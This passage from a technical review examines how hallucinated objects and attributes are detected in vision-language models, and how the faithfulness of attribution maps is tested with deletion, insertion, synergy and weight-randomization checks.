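|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word | 70.3 | 64.3 | 65.5 |
| Logit lens on image tokens | 73.9 | 66.6 | 64.8 |
| Attention to the image, middle layers (SVAR) | 74.4 | 74.0 | 73.8 |
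| Contextual embeddings (Contextual Lens) | 70.9 | 77.2 | 71.3 |
| Attention to earlier text (PAS) | 82.5 | 75.4 | 74.0 |
| Image–text similarity (GLSim) | 84.1 | 67.2 | 69.7 |
| VisER | 86.2 | 82.5 | 80.1 |

VisER leads the best alternative by 2 to 6 points, and each alternative does badly on at least one model. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which looks high for any method because most mentioned objects are real. On MiniGPT-4, a detector based on the spread of the word probabilities ranked objects worse than chance (45.8) but still had a precision–recall area of 82.4.

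### Equal attention, different content

*Same Attention, Different Truths* tested the common explanation that a model hallucinates because it attends too little to the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 500 COCO photographs, real and invented objects received similar amounts of attention in layers 20 to 27, where object words drew most on the image. The same comparison found no significant difference in LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra-7B or Qwen2-VL-7B. In *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops* (2026), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also argue that attention weights alone don't reliably separate invented from correct output, and they combine the weights with gradients.

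Despite this result, attention can still be informative in some layers. SVAR, which detects invented objects from the amount of attention in layers 5 to 18, reached an AUROC of about 74 in VisER's comparison, well above chance but far from reliable. Two attention maps can also have the same total attention but differ greatly in how concentrated it is.

*Same Attention, Different Truths* found a clearer difference by applying the logit lens to the patches with the most attention. For a real suitcase, the patches decoded to fragments such as "suit" and "lug". For an invented handbag, the patch decoded to "bottle", and for an invented bicycle, to "truck" or "motor". The attention maps pointed to definite places, but the hidden states there didn't support the object's name.

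The study turned this into a detector that takes the three patches with the most attention and checks whether any of their top words is similar in meaning to the object word. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, 79% of the objects it flagged were invented, and it caught 80% of all invented objects. The figures for SVAR were 65% and 72%. Checking only one patch caught 85% of invented objects, but only 59% of the flagged objects were invented. Real objects often fail this stricter check because, as Neo and colleagues found, most of an object's patches don't have its name as their top word. On Qwen2-VL-7B, the detector's figures were 69% and 71%. The supplement attributes these lower figures to the logit lens giving meaningful words only in the last one or two layers.

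To find the cause of each invented object, the study masked the image patches that received the most attention and had the model describe the image again. If the object disappeared, the study classified the error as visual uncertainty, meaning that an ambiguous region had misled the model. If the object remained, it classified the error as a contextual prior. The ratio was about two to one.

This ratio is a rough estimate, since a new description can omit an object because the model wrote about something else. In one example from Shikra-7B, the description after masking no longer mentioned the invented bottles on a bathroom counter, but it mentioned several toothbrushes instead. Masking the same number of random patches would show how often objects disappear from the description by chance.

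The two categories also don't match the three causes. If an oven in the image led the model to invent a microwave, masking the oven could remove the microwave, and the study would count a correctly read region as visual uncertainty. If an oven and a sink both led the model to invent it, masking the oven might change nothing, as with the two dogs, and the study would count the sink's influence as a contextual prior. In several of the persistent cases, the attended patches decoded to real objects, such as a vent for an invented microwave and a lamp for an invented chair. These cases are as consistent with suggestion by a real object as with a purely textual prior.

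### The fewest regions that correct an answer

Chen and colleagues looked for image regions that mislead models on the yes-or-no questions in RePOPE, a version of POPE with corrected labels. For questions a model had answered wrongly, they used EAGLE to rank the image regions by their support for the right answer, which places misleading regions last. They then removed misleading regions until the model generated the correct answer.

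They report the average minimal correction region, which is the share of regions they had to remove to correct an error, so lower is better. They also report the correction rate, which is the percentage of errors they corrected by removing at most 10% of the regions, or six of the 64 that EAGLE normally uses.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 56.1% / 19.7% | 66.2% / 35.4% | 40.8% / 36.4% |
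| iGOS++ | 47.7% / 37.5% | 53.6% / 32.4% | 43.0% / 38.8% |
| Token Activation Map | 58.3% / 18.8% | 58.4% / 22.5% | 48.0% / 28.6% |
| EAGLE | 8.4% / 77.5% | 14.4% / 73.9% | 6.8% / 80.0% |

Each pair gives the minimal correction region, then the correction rate. EAGLE corrects most errors by removing only a few regions, while the other methods usually have to remove about half of the image. In the examples, the models appear to have misread the image. LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard because of a surfboard-like shape, Qwen2.5-VL mistook a reflective surface for a phone, and InternVL3.5 confused a fork with a spoon.

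These rates are good evidence that a small change to the image can correct the answer, but weaker evidence that the removed regions caused the error. EAGLE's search selects combinations that make the right answer more likely, so some may work only because the mask creates an unusual image. A useful control would be to run the same search on correct "No" answers and see how often removing six regions produces a false "Yes".

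The rates also mix invented objects with real objects that the model missed. Qwen2.5-VL's description of a truck hidden behind a black shape counts as a correction from "No" to "Yes", although the mask may have suggested a hidden vehicle.

### Stronger evidence against stronger statements

*DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varies the image and the text separately. In a pilot on POPE with LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B, cropping the photograph around an object the models had missed corrected many false denials, and strengthening the text overturned many correct answers.

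The full benchmark has 124 generated scenes. Each contains one object unusual for the setting and lacks one typical object, which an image editor removed. To strengthen the visual evidence, Wang and colleagues crop the scene first to the unusual object's surroundings and then to the object itself. To strengthen the text, they keep the image fixed and put a false statement before the question. For the unusual object, the false statement is that it is absent, introduced by "I suspect", "I believe" or "I am certain". A neutral version has no statement.

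Perception Ability is 100 minus the average percentage of present objects that the model denies in the two cropped views. Prior Robust combines the errors over the four levels of text:

$$\text{PriorRobust} = 100\left(1 - \frac{A + B}{2}\right),$$

where $A$ is the area under the curve of false denials and $B$ is the area under the curve of false affirmations, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If false denials rise through 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%, then $A$ is (5 + 20 + 40 + 30)/300 = 0.32. If $B$ is 0.17, Prior Robust is about 76.

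| Model | Perception Ability | Prior Robust |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 78.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 92.7 | 91.5 |

A model that always answered "Yes" would score 100 for Perception Ability, because that measure counts only false denials. It would score 50 for Prior Robust, because it would be right about every present object and wrong about every absent one. InstructBLIP-7B and the two LLaVA models score far below 50, so they must often change their answers to agree with the false statement. The closed models do this much less often.

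This makes DO-Bench a good test of whether text can override the image, but the text is unusually direct. A model that agrees with "I am certain there is no dog in the image" may be following the user's claim, which is different from adding a microwave to a kitchen because of patterns in its training data. Tests that use the neutral prompt and ask about typical objects missing from the image are closer to the ordinary case.

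Wang and colleagues also combined all three views with all four levels of text in four InternVL2.5 models. Cropping reduced false denials at every level of text, and stronger statements increased them in every view. Both sources therefore affected the same decisions, so an error may have no single cause. A small set based on 50 real photographs showed the same trends as the generated scenes.

### Do misleading images or priors explain more errors?

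*When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026), by Zhang, Zhan and Wang, challenges the idea that language priors cause most hallucinations. It studies attributes instead of objects, with questions such as "Is the jacket leather?" For each question, the researchers measured the margin between the logits of "yes" and "no", once with the photograph $I$ and once with a plain grey image $I_0$:

$$\delta_{\text{vis}} = z_{\text{yes}}(I) - z_{\text{no}}(I), \qquad \delta_{\text{prior}} = z_{\text{yes}}(I_0) - z_{\text{no}}(I_0).$$

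Zhang and colleagues collected 10,791 answers from three models to questions whose correct answer was "no". The rank correlation between $\delta_{\text{vis}}$ and wrongly answering "yes" was 0.76 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 0.76 for InternVL3.5-4B and 0.84 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. For $\delta_{\text{prior}}$, the correlations were 0.18, 0.07 and 0.07, in the same order. They conclude that the visual signal explains these errors much better than the language prior does.

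The comparison favors $\delta_{\text{vis}}$ because this margin determines the answer, which is "yes" when the margin is positive and "no" when it is negative. It would therefore correlate strongly with errors even if the image had no influence. Suppose the margin is 2.0 with the grey image ($\delta_{\text{prior}}$) and 1.5 with the photograph ($\delta_{\text{vis}}$), and the correct answer is "no". The prior caused the error and the photograph reduced the margin, yet $\delta_{\text{vis}}$ is still positive. The study's derivation indicates that the image's contribution is closer to $\delta_{\text{vis}} - \delta_{\text{prior}}$, which is −0.5 here.

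A supporting test has the same flaw. No model hallucinated in the 278 cases where $\delta_{\text{prior}}$ was positive and $\delta_{\text{vis}}$ was negative, but this is true by definition, since a negative $\delta_{\text{vis}}$ means that the model answered "no". The cases show that a photograph can outweigh a prior, but they don't show how often it fails to do so.

The low correlations for $\delta_{\text{prior}}$ are more informative, because they mean that a model's answer to a grey image is a poor guide to which photographs it will get wrong. Even so, the prior can influence how often the model errs on a particular word. Colour words with a higher average $\delta_{\text{prior}}$ had more false positives (a correlation of 0.42 over 49 words), though for materials the correlation was 0.03.

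Subtracting a multiple of $\delta_{\text{prior}}$ from the margin gave similar results. False positives for colour fell from 33.8% to 22.2% on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from 31.6% to 15.4% on InternVL3.5-4B, and from 47.2% to 29.8% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. False positives for material didn't change on Qwen or InternVL. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement for colour to correcting a badly placed threshold, but it would also be expected if a prior toward "yes" contributed to the errors. Some of the improvement came from answering "yes" less often, since Qwen's accuracy on colour rose only from 73.9% to 75.1%.

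The best evidence for misleading images comes from materials such as rubber, paper and leather. With the grey image, the models did not lean toward "yes" for these words, so the photographs must have pushed them toward the wrong answers. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's false-positive rates were 44% for rubber, 42% for paper and 26% for leather. Label errors don't explain these rates, but they do explain most of the apparent errors for steel, where the rate fell from 45.5% to 4.5% after the researchers removed doubtful cases. A trained classifier could partly recover the correct material from layer 28 of 36, so some of the evidence was present but unused, as Veikherman and colleagues found for attributes in other models.

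The studies may disagree because they differ in whether they test attributes or objects, and in whether they use questions or captions. They also differ in what they count as a prior.

| Study | Task | Evidence of influence from text | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Same Attention, Different Truths* | Objects in captions | Object survives masking | About a third of errors |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes/no, objects | False statement changes the answer | Strong in older open models |
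| Zhang and colleagues | Yes/no, attributes | Margin with a grey image | Some for colour, none found for material |

Results depend on the attribute, since colour and material gave different results in the same format with the same models. The format alone doesn't determine whether errors come from text or from the image. DO-Bench found strong textual influence in yes-or-no questions, while *Same Attention, Different Truths* classified most errors in captions as visual. Still, a short question gives the model much less text to build on than a long caption, so a grey-image test of questions probably underestimates the influence of language priors on captions.

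To separate these factors, a researcher could test the same photographs and absent objects in two formats, by asking about each object directly and by scoring its name at a fixed point in a caption. Both formats would use the same measure, the change in log-probability with and without the image. Repeating the test with absent attributes would show whether the type of content also matters.

### Correcting the model with its own attributions

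If hallucinations come from relying too little on the image, increasing the image's contribution to the answer should reduce them. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* does this with a method called LIME. It uses AttnLRP to score how much each image and text token contributes to the next word, then adjusts the language model's keys and values to increase the image's share of that contribution. The model's weights stay fixed, and LIME discards the adjustment after each word.

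The adjustment $\Delta$ minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{P}} \log \frac{e^{\Phi_i/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\Phi_k/\tau}} \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\Delta} \,\|\, p\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of visual tokens, $\Phi_i$ is the relevance of token $i$ after the adjustment, and the sum over $k$ covers image and text tokens. $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in relevance. The second term keeps the new word probabilities $p_{\Delta}$ close to the original $p$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it does so.

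LIME raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy on POPE from 79.8% to 87.9%, and its accuracy on the adversarial split from 76.0% to 85.5%. In captions, CHAIR$_S$ fell from 52.0% to 42.7% and CHAIR$_I$ from 15.8% to 13.0%, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 75.2% to 72.0%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CHAIR$_S$ fell from 25.6% to 21.2% while the share of real objects mentioned rose slightly.

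*Same Attention, Different Truths* acts on individual words. If its detector flags an object, the method masks the image patches that received the most attention and generates a new caption. If the object is still there, the method mixes the logit-lens scores of the most attended patch into the model's word scores. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, masking alone lowered CHAIR$_S$ from 49.8% to 34.2%, and the two steps together lowered it to 26.8%. On AMBER, another test of descriptions, the model named almost the same share of real objects as before (51.2%, compared with 51.0%).

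The method worked best when the patch's scores completely replaced the model's own. In one example, "microwave" became "ventilation system", which seems to be a real correction. In another, two benches became "two Hinweis signs", apparently because the logit lens returned the German word for "notice". Neither replacement is on CHAIR's list of objects, so neither can count as an error. Part of the measured gain may therefore come from replacing words that CHAIR checks with words that it doesn't.

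Neither improvement proves that the maps are right. LIME's loss doesn't change if two image patches swap their relevance scores, so it never rewards the correct location. On its own, the loss is lowest when relevance is spread evenly over the image. LIME could reduce errors by increasing the image's overall influence on the answer, even if the map marked the wrong patches.

The maps became more plausible. In 100 POPE examples with the object present, the image's share of relevance rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is unsurprising because LIME optimizes for it. The share of image relevance inside the object's box rose from 0.27 to 0.35 after seven steps, close to the 0.37 reached by a version that was given the box. This second increase is more interesting because the loss contains no information about the box. But all these examples contained the object, so they don't show whether the original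 maps correctly identified the sources of invented objects.

Other methods achieve similar gains without relevance maps. In the same POPE comparison, MemVR and V-ITI, which modify the model's hidden states, reached average accuracies of 86.9% and 87.0%. A more direct test of AttnLRP's role would be to replace it in LIME with a rule that makes poor maps, such as gradient times input. If accuracy rose just as much, the improvement would not be evidence that AttnLRP's maps are faithful.

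## Testing whether a map is faithful

Plausibility and faithfulness need different tests, and a good result on one kind is weak evidence for the other.

### Comparing a map with a human annotation

The Pointing Game checks only a map's brightest point, while mask overlap (intersection over union) compares the whole bright region with the object's outline. A map has no sharp edge, so someone has to choose the brightness at which the bright region begins. Bousselham and colleagues try 20 levels for each image and keep the one that fits the outline best. They also use the Energy Pointing Game, which is the share of the map's total score inside the outline:

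$$\text{EPG} = \frac{\sum_j A_j M_j}{\sum_j A_j},$$

where $A_j$ is the score of cell $j$, and $M_j$ is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside.

Suppose a dog covers 20 cells of a 100-cell grid. Ten of its cells score 1 and ten score 0.5, while 40 background cells score 0.25 and the other 40 score 0. The brightest point is on the dog, and a cut-off of 0.3 gives a perfect overlap of 100%. The energy score is only 15/(15 + 10) = 60% because it counts the faint background. The overlap also overstates how well the map works in practice, since a user with a new photograph has no outline to help choose the cut-off.

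None of these scores involves the assistant's output, so a separate network that outlines objects could do very well on all of them. Agreement with where people look, which Shen used to test GLIMPSE, has the same limitation.

Bousselham and colleagues use a test that does involve the output. They replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with an average colour, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. At each step they divide the perplexity of a fixed answer by its original perplexity, and they report the area under the curve of these ratios. If the perplexity never changes, the ratio stays at 1 and the area is 0.9. The table compares four maps for LLaVA-1.5, and higher values are better in every column.

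| Map | Best overlap with outlines | Score inside outlines | Deletion area, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 19.1% | 16.0% | 2.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 28.9% | 19.3% | 1.43 |
| Chefer update | 21.0% | 17.1% | 2.06 |
| DEX-AR | 36.3% | 27.8% | 2.31 |

Grad-CAM is clearly more plausible than raw attention, but deleting the pixels it marks has a much smaller effect. A method can therefore rank higher than another on overlap but lower on deletion. The two tests use different photographs and answers, so they don't prove that any single map passed one and failed the other. A map can also do well on deletion and poorly on overlap if the model relies on something a person would not mark, such as the road under a car.

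### What distorts deletion and insertion scores

Deleting pixels can damage an image in ways that have little to do with the pixels' importance. Bousselham and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients on BakLLaVA, a relative of LLaVA-1.5 with a different language model. When they removed the pixels the method scored highest first, the deletion area on ImageNet was 13.50, second only to DEX-AR's 18.10. But when they removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, the area was 12.77, compared with 2.48 for DEX-AR. Removing pixels in almost any order hurt the model, so the 13.50 is little evidence that the method ranked them correctly. A likely reason is that the map's scores vary from pixel to pixel, and removing scattered pixels leaves an image that looks like noise.

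Xing and colleagues' insertion area depended heavily on whether they used a blurred or a blank replacement image, so a ranking of methods is more convincing if it holds for both.

Some tests also remove more of the input for some maps than for others. Huang and Chan (2026) describe this problem in text models in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. In the tests they examine, each word stays in the input with a probability equal to its attribution score. A map with an average score of 0.6 keeps about 60% of the words, while one with an average of 0.2 keeps about 20%. The first may preserve the output better just because more of the text remains.

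Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that all maps keep the same expected share of the input. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.09 average 0.35. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, which average 0.55, and their order stays the same. After this correction, no method was consistently best at finding words sufficient for the output. Ordinary deletion curves don't need the correction because they remove equal shares of the image, but a test that hides everything above a brightness threshold does.

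When an answer doesn't depend on the image, all maps score about the same. On VQAv2, the eight methods that Bousselham and colleagues tested on LLaVA-1.5 had deletion areas between 0.88 and 0.93, about what they would be if perplexity had not changed. But when the lowest-scoring pixels were removed first, the area was 0.89 for raw attention and between 0.77 and 0.80 for the other methods, so most of the maps did separate more useful pixels from less useful ones.

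These tests also use the correct answer as the fixed target instead of the model's own answer. For a photograph of a coucal, the target is "coucal" even if the model would have written "a bird", so the score measures which pixels support a word the model might never have used.

Finally, methods such as EAGLE and iGOS++ have an advantage on the curves because they optimize nearly the same quantities that the curves measure. A fairer test uses a replacement that the search did not use, or has the model write a new answer.

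### The tennis racket

The model can also draw on the question's text for its answer. In *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) take the question "Is there a tennis racket?" and use a human-drawn box around the racket as the map. When they delete parts of the image in the order the map ranks them, the model's confidence hardly falls, so the box gets a bad deletion score.

In the extreme case, the model gives the answer a probability of 1 from the text alone. Every map, including a random one, then has a deletion area of 1, the worst possible value, and an insertion area of 1, the best possible value.

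The box shows where the racket is, but not whether the model used it. Ky and colleagues nonetheless treat the box as a perfect explanation that the deletion test wrongly penalizes. If the model answered "Yes" because of the question's wording rather than the racket, the box is plausible but unfaithful. If the model used the racket but would have given the same answer from the text alone, the box marks real evidence that the deletion test misses. The test also misses real evidence when an image shows two dogs and either is enough for the model to produce the word "dog". A flat deletion curve can't distinguish these cases.

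The researchers also ranked eight attribution methods and a random baseline by insertion area minus deletion area, first removing image patches and then words of the question. The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between the two rankings was −0.06. It was 0.22 on RePOPE and 0.50 on MMStar. On RePOPE with an InternVL model, for instance, rollout was best for images (0.211, compared with 0.033 for AttnLRP), while AttnLRP was best for text (0.239, compared with 0.124 for rollout).

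Ky and colleagues take this contradiction as evidence that testing image and text separately is unreliable. The contradiction is good evidence that one ranking can't substitute for the other, but the two rankings could both be right, because a method can be good at ranking patches and bad at ranking words. The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only nine entries, and even the 0.50 on MMStar was not statistically significant ($p$ = 0.08).

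### Scoring image and text together

Their proposed metric, Synergistic Faithfulness, measures how the effect of removing patches and words together differs from the effects of removing them separately. Let $f(I, T)$ be the probability of the model's answer given image $I$ and question $T$. $I_k$ is the highest-scoring share $k$ of the patches, and $T_k$ is the highest-scoring share $k$ of the words. The deletion term is

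$$D(k) = f(I \setminus I_k, T \setminus T_k) - f(I \setminus I_k, T) - f(I, T \setminus T_k) + f(I, T).$$

The insertion term starts from a heavily blurred image and masked words, both written $\emptyset$:

$$N(k) = f(I_k, T_k) - f(I_k, \emptyset) - f(\emptyset, T_k) + f(\emptyset, \emptyset).$$

The final score averages the areas under the two curves:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{syn}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \big(D(k) + N(k)\big)\, dk.$$

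The next table shows the deletion term for four simple cases. In the first three, the map correctly marks the patches and words that matter.

| Case | Nothing removed | Patches removed | Words removed | Both removed | $D(k)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer needs both image and text | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +1 |
| Either one is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1 |
| Text is enough, image is not | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 1 − 0 + 1 = 0 |
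| Map marks irrelevant patches and words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 |

Pure synergy gives +1 and full redundancy gives −1. On a fully redundant question, a correct map therefore scores lower than an irrelevant one, which gets 0. The insertion term has the same problem, so the metric can rank correct maps last on redundant questions.

The tennis racket is probably closer to the third case. The question alone may make "Yes" a likely answer, but a photograph of a racket without the question does not especially favor it. A correct map and an irrelevant map then both score 0.

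These results occur because every map arrives at the same value when $k$ reaches 1, since all patches and words have been removed. A better map reaches that value sooner, which raises its score if the value is positive and lowers it if the value is negative. Researchers could compute this final value first, which takes four runs of the model and no map, and apply the metric only to questions where it is clearly positive. For redundant questions, the joint deletion test in *Tracing the Evidence* is more suitable because it removes patches and words together without subtracting their separate effects. Under this test, a correct map would make the probability fall from 1 to 0 in the second case.

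Ky and colleagues validated their metric against the Shapley interaction index, which averages the same four-part difference over all possible sets of other visible features. Calculating the index exactly for about 2,000 patches and words is impossible, so they grouped the patches and words into eight players: the top patches, the top words, and six groups that each mixed some of the remaining patches and words. This left 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Over 200 examples, the metric's rank correlation with the exact index for these eight players was 0.92. The metric took 11 seconds per example, and the exact index took 281.

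The correlation shows that the metric approximates the index, but not that either one measures faithfulness. Some of the agreement also follows from how the two are defined. With eight players, the index gives a weight of one seventh to each possible number of other visible players, from zero to six. The insertion term is the case with zero and the deletion term is the case with six, so together they make up two sevenths of the index.

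### Why the rankings disagree

Ky and colleagues compared the methods on RePOPE, MMStar and CV-Bench. They estimated each method's average advantage over random maps with a statistical model that accounts for differences between assistants, datasets and questions. The table shows this advantage, then the average MMStar scores for each assistant. The paper calls the InternVL model version 3.5 in the main text but version 2 in the appendix.

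| Method | Overall advantage | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InternVL, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.029 | 0.079 | 0.057 | 0.246 |
| Rollout | 0.028 | 0.078 | 0.072 | 0.249 |
| Chefer update | 0.026 | 0.068 | 0.066 | 0.276 |
| Gradient times input | 0.017 | 0.065 | 0.051 | 0.219 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.016 | 0.072 | 0.049 | 0.204 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.011 | 0.070 | 0.055 | 0.183 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.056 | 0.183 |
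| Token Activation Map | 0.008 | 0.068 | 0.048 | 0.221 |
| Random | 0 | 0.068 | 0.046 | 0.172 |

Excluding random maps, the methods designed for vision-language assistants rank last. AttnLRP ranks first overall, but only because of its results on RePOPE. On the other two datasets, it ranks third, behind the Chefer update and rollout. Most of the variation in scores comes from InternVL. On MMStar with Qwen2.5-VL, the Chefer update and Token Activation Map score the same as random maps.

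In the image-only results for Qwen2.5-VL, every method's insertion area minus deletion area was between −0.005 and 0.008 on all three datasets, no better than random. The model may have been able to give many of the answers from the blurred image, or the patches and map scores may have been misaligned, which is an easy mistake with a model that merges patches. Gong and colleagues, however, found differences between methods on the same model. On COCO captions, their method's deletion score was 5.46% lower than the next best when they removed 5% of the pixels, and 2.57% lower when they removed 30%.

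Ky and colleagues suggest that Token Activation Map and LLaVA-CAM mark whatever is visually prominent. When they asked a model how many scarves were in a photograph, both methods highlighted a bright red mat and a person's torso. When they asked whether there was a person, the model answered "Yes". The person stood at the far right of a boat, but both methods marked the cattle in the middle.

The choice of target is another possible explanation. In the scarf example, the model answered with the letter B, so that letter was the target for every method. Token Activation Map scores patches by how strongly their states favour the chosen token. No patch looks like the letter B, so the patch states provide little evidence for the map. The answer "Yes" poses much the same problem. Li and colleagues and Liang and colleagues tested Token Activation Map mainly on captions, where the target is often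 the name of a visible object. Ky and colleagues exclude captions because a fixed prompt such as "Describe this image" makes the attribution of the prompt's words trivial.

The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. Token Activation Map can be a good choice for explaining "frisbee" in a caption but a poor one for explaining a multiple-choice answer. *AnswerMap*'s deletion test on questions also ranked Token Activation Map below the Chefer update. The benchmark does not show that methods designed for assistants are generally less faithful, especially since it left out EAGLE and iGOS++, which do not score the words of the question.

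### Randomizing the weights

A map may look convincing even if it hardly depends on what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared the maps of image classifiers with the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model, and found that some looked strikingly similar. People expect a heat map to show an object's outline, so they can easily mistake an edge detector's output for an explanation.

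The main test replaces the model's trained weights with random ones and computes the map again. A map that explains what the model learned should change. For the function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new map. Cascading randomization starts with the top layer, then randomizes the one below it as well, and continues until no trained weights remain. Another version randomizes single layers and leaves the rest intact. A related test trains a second model on shuffled labels, which it can only memorize, and compares its maps with those of the original.

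Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized. Results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on how the maps were compared. A bird was still recognizable in these maps after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because multiplying by the input copies the image's shapes into the map. The rank correlation stayed high for absolute scores but fell to zero almost immediately when signs were included.

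*FedXCrop* (2026) shows that a plausible map can do badly on this test. It compares SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps for a classifier that identifies crop diseases from photographs of leaves. SmoothGrad's maps pointed to the diseased area more often, but randomizing the classifier's output layer and last feature block left them with a rank correlation of 0.81 with the originals, compared with 0.37 for Grad-CAM's. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to 0.32 only after earlier layers were randomized too.

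### Problems with similarity scores

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) accept that a map should depend on the model's weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the weights are randomized. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP did badly on this test but predicted the effects of occlusion better than plain gradients did.

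One reason is that noise gets an excellent score. The structural similarity index, which Adebayo and colleagues used among other measures, compares two maps $A$ and $B$ in small windows and includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps in the window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of random noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is close to zero. A method that produces noise therefore appears highly sensitive to the weights.

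The other reason is that randomizing the top of a network leaves part of its behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't use it, whatever their weights, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomization. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, preserve even more of that behaviour. Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of the classifier ResNet-34 and found that its class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals. Assistants have skip connections around every attention and feed-forward block, so this criticism applies to them too.

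The choice of similarity measure can reverse the conclusion of a test. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a classifier for medical images produces its own maps. After full randomization, the cosine similarity between old and new maps was 0.963, which suggests that almost nothing changed, but their brightest 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is unreliable for smooth maps without negative scores because it stays high when each map's scores are all close to their average. For example, the maps (5, 4, 4, 4) and (4, 4, 4, 5) have a cosine of 72/73 ≈ 0.99, even though their brightest patches differ.

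Even if a map stays truly similar after the network's weights are randomized, that doesn't prove the method ignored the weights. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) represents attribution as a set of weighted paths from the output back to the input and measures the distance between sets of paths. In its tests on image classifiers, the paths could differ clearly between the trained and randomized networks even when the maps looked alike.

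### Randomization tests for assistants

Published research seems to contain no weight-randomization results for maps of vision-language assistants. Ky and colleagues' benchmark does not include the test. Recent examples of the test concern image classifiers. In *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025), the attention maps broke down under cascading randomization. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten layers chosen at random and scores the change as one minus the absolute correlation, so a map with all its signs reversed counts as unchanged.

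The randomization test would need some adjustment for an assistant. A model with random weights writes nonsense, so the original answer has to stay fixed. The result also depends on which weights are randomized. Randomizing only the output head stops the model from predicting the word but leaves a raw attention map unchanged, because attention does not use the output head. A logit-lens map changes completely, because each of its scores is a product with the output head's weights. This confirms that the logit-lens map depends on the chosen word, but not that it marks the right evidence.

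Randomizing the top eight of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers leaves attention in the other 24 unchanged, so an attention map averaged over all layers will look similar even though the model's predictions have become useless. Randomizing the image encoder is a better way to find maps that only copy shapes from the photograph. If a map still outlines a dog in the photograph after the encoder is randomized, the outline can't come from anything the encoder learned.

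### Changing the image, question or region

An easier test, which needs no access to the weights, is to swap the photograph while keeping the question and answer fixed. Bright spots that stay in place may reflect attention sinks or a preference for the centre of the image. *AnswerMap* uses a test of this kind, with another example's photograph as the control. A researcher can also delete parts of the original photograph using a map made from a different one, then compare the effect with that of the correct map. The difference shows how much of the deletion score depends on having the right photograph.

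Changing the question tests whether the map explains the answer or only the contents of the image. For a photograph of a dog on a sofa, the map for "What animal is this?" should differ from the map for "What colour is the sofa?". The questions should concern separate objects, since two questions with the same evidence should have similar maps. LLaVA-1.5's raw logit-lens map for "Yes" fails a similar test because it is the same for every question about a given photograph. Rewording a question without changing its meaning should also leave the map much the same, if the answer stays the same.

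Deletion results need a comparison with random regions of equal size. In Ky and colleagues' benchmark, random maps had an average score of 0.073 and AttnLRP had 0.102, so choosing regions at random was enough to get most of AttnLRP's score. Shape matters too, because greying out eight neighbouring cells can hide a whole dog, while eight scattered cells may leave it recognizable. Moving the map's own top region to random places preserves its size and shape. This needs many repetitions, because a single random choice can be misleading, as Kadir and Sonntag found with attention heads chosen at random from matching layers.

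### A minimum set of tests

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that an attribution is meaningful only together with the assumptions behind it, such as what replaces a missing feature. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A published map should therefore specify the exact words it explains, whether the target is a logit or a probability, what replaced the removed regions, and how token scores became pixels. The following tests would then be a reasonable minimum:

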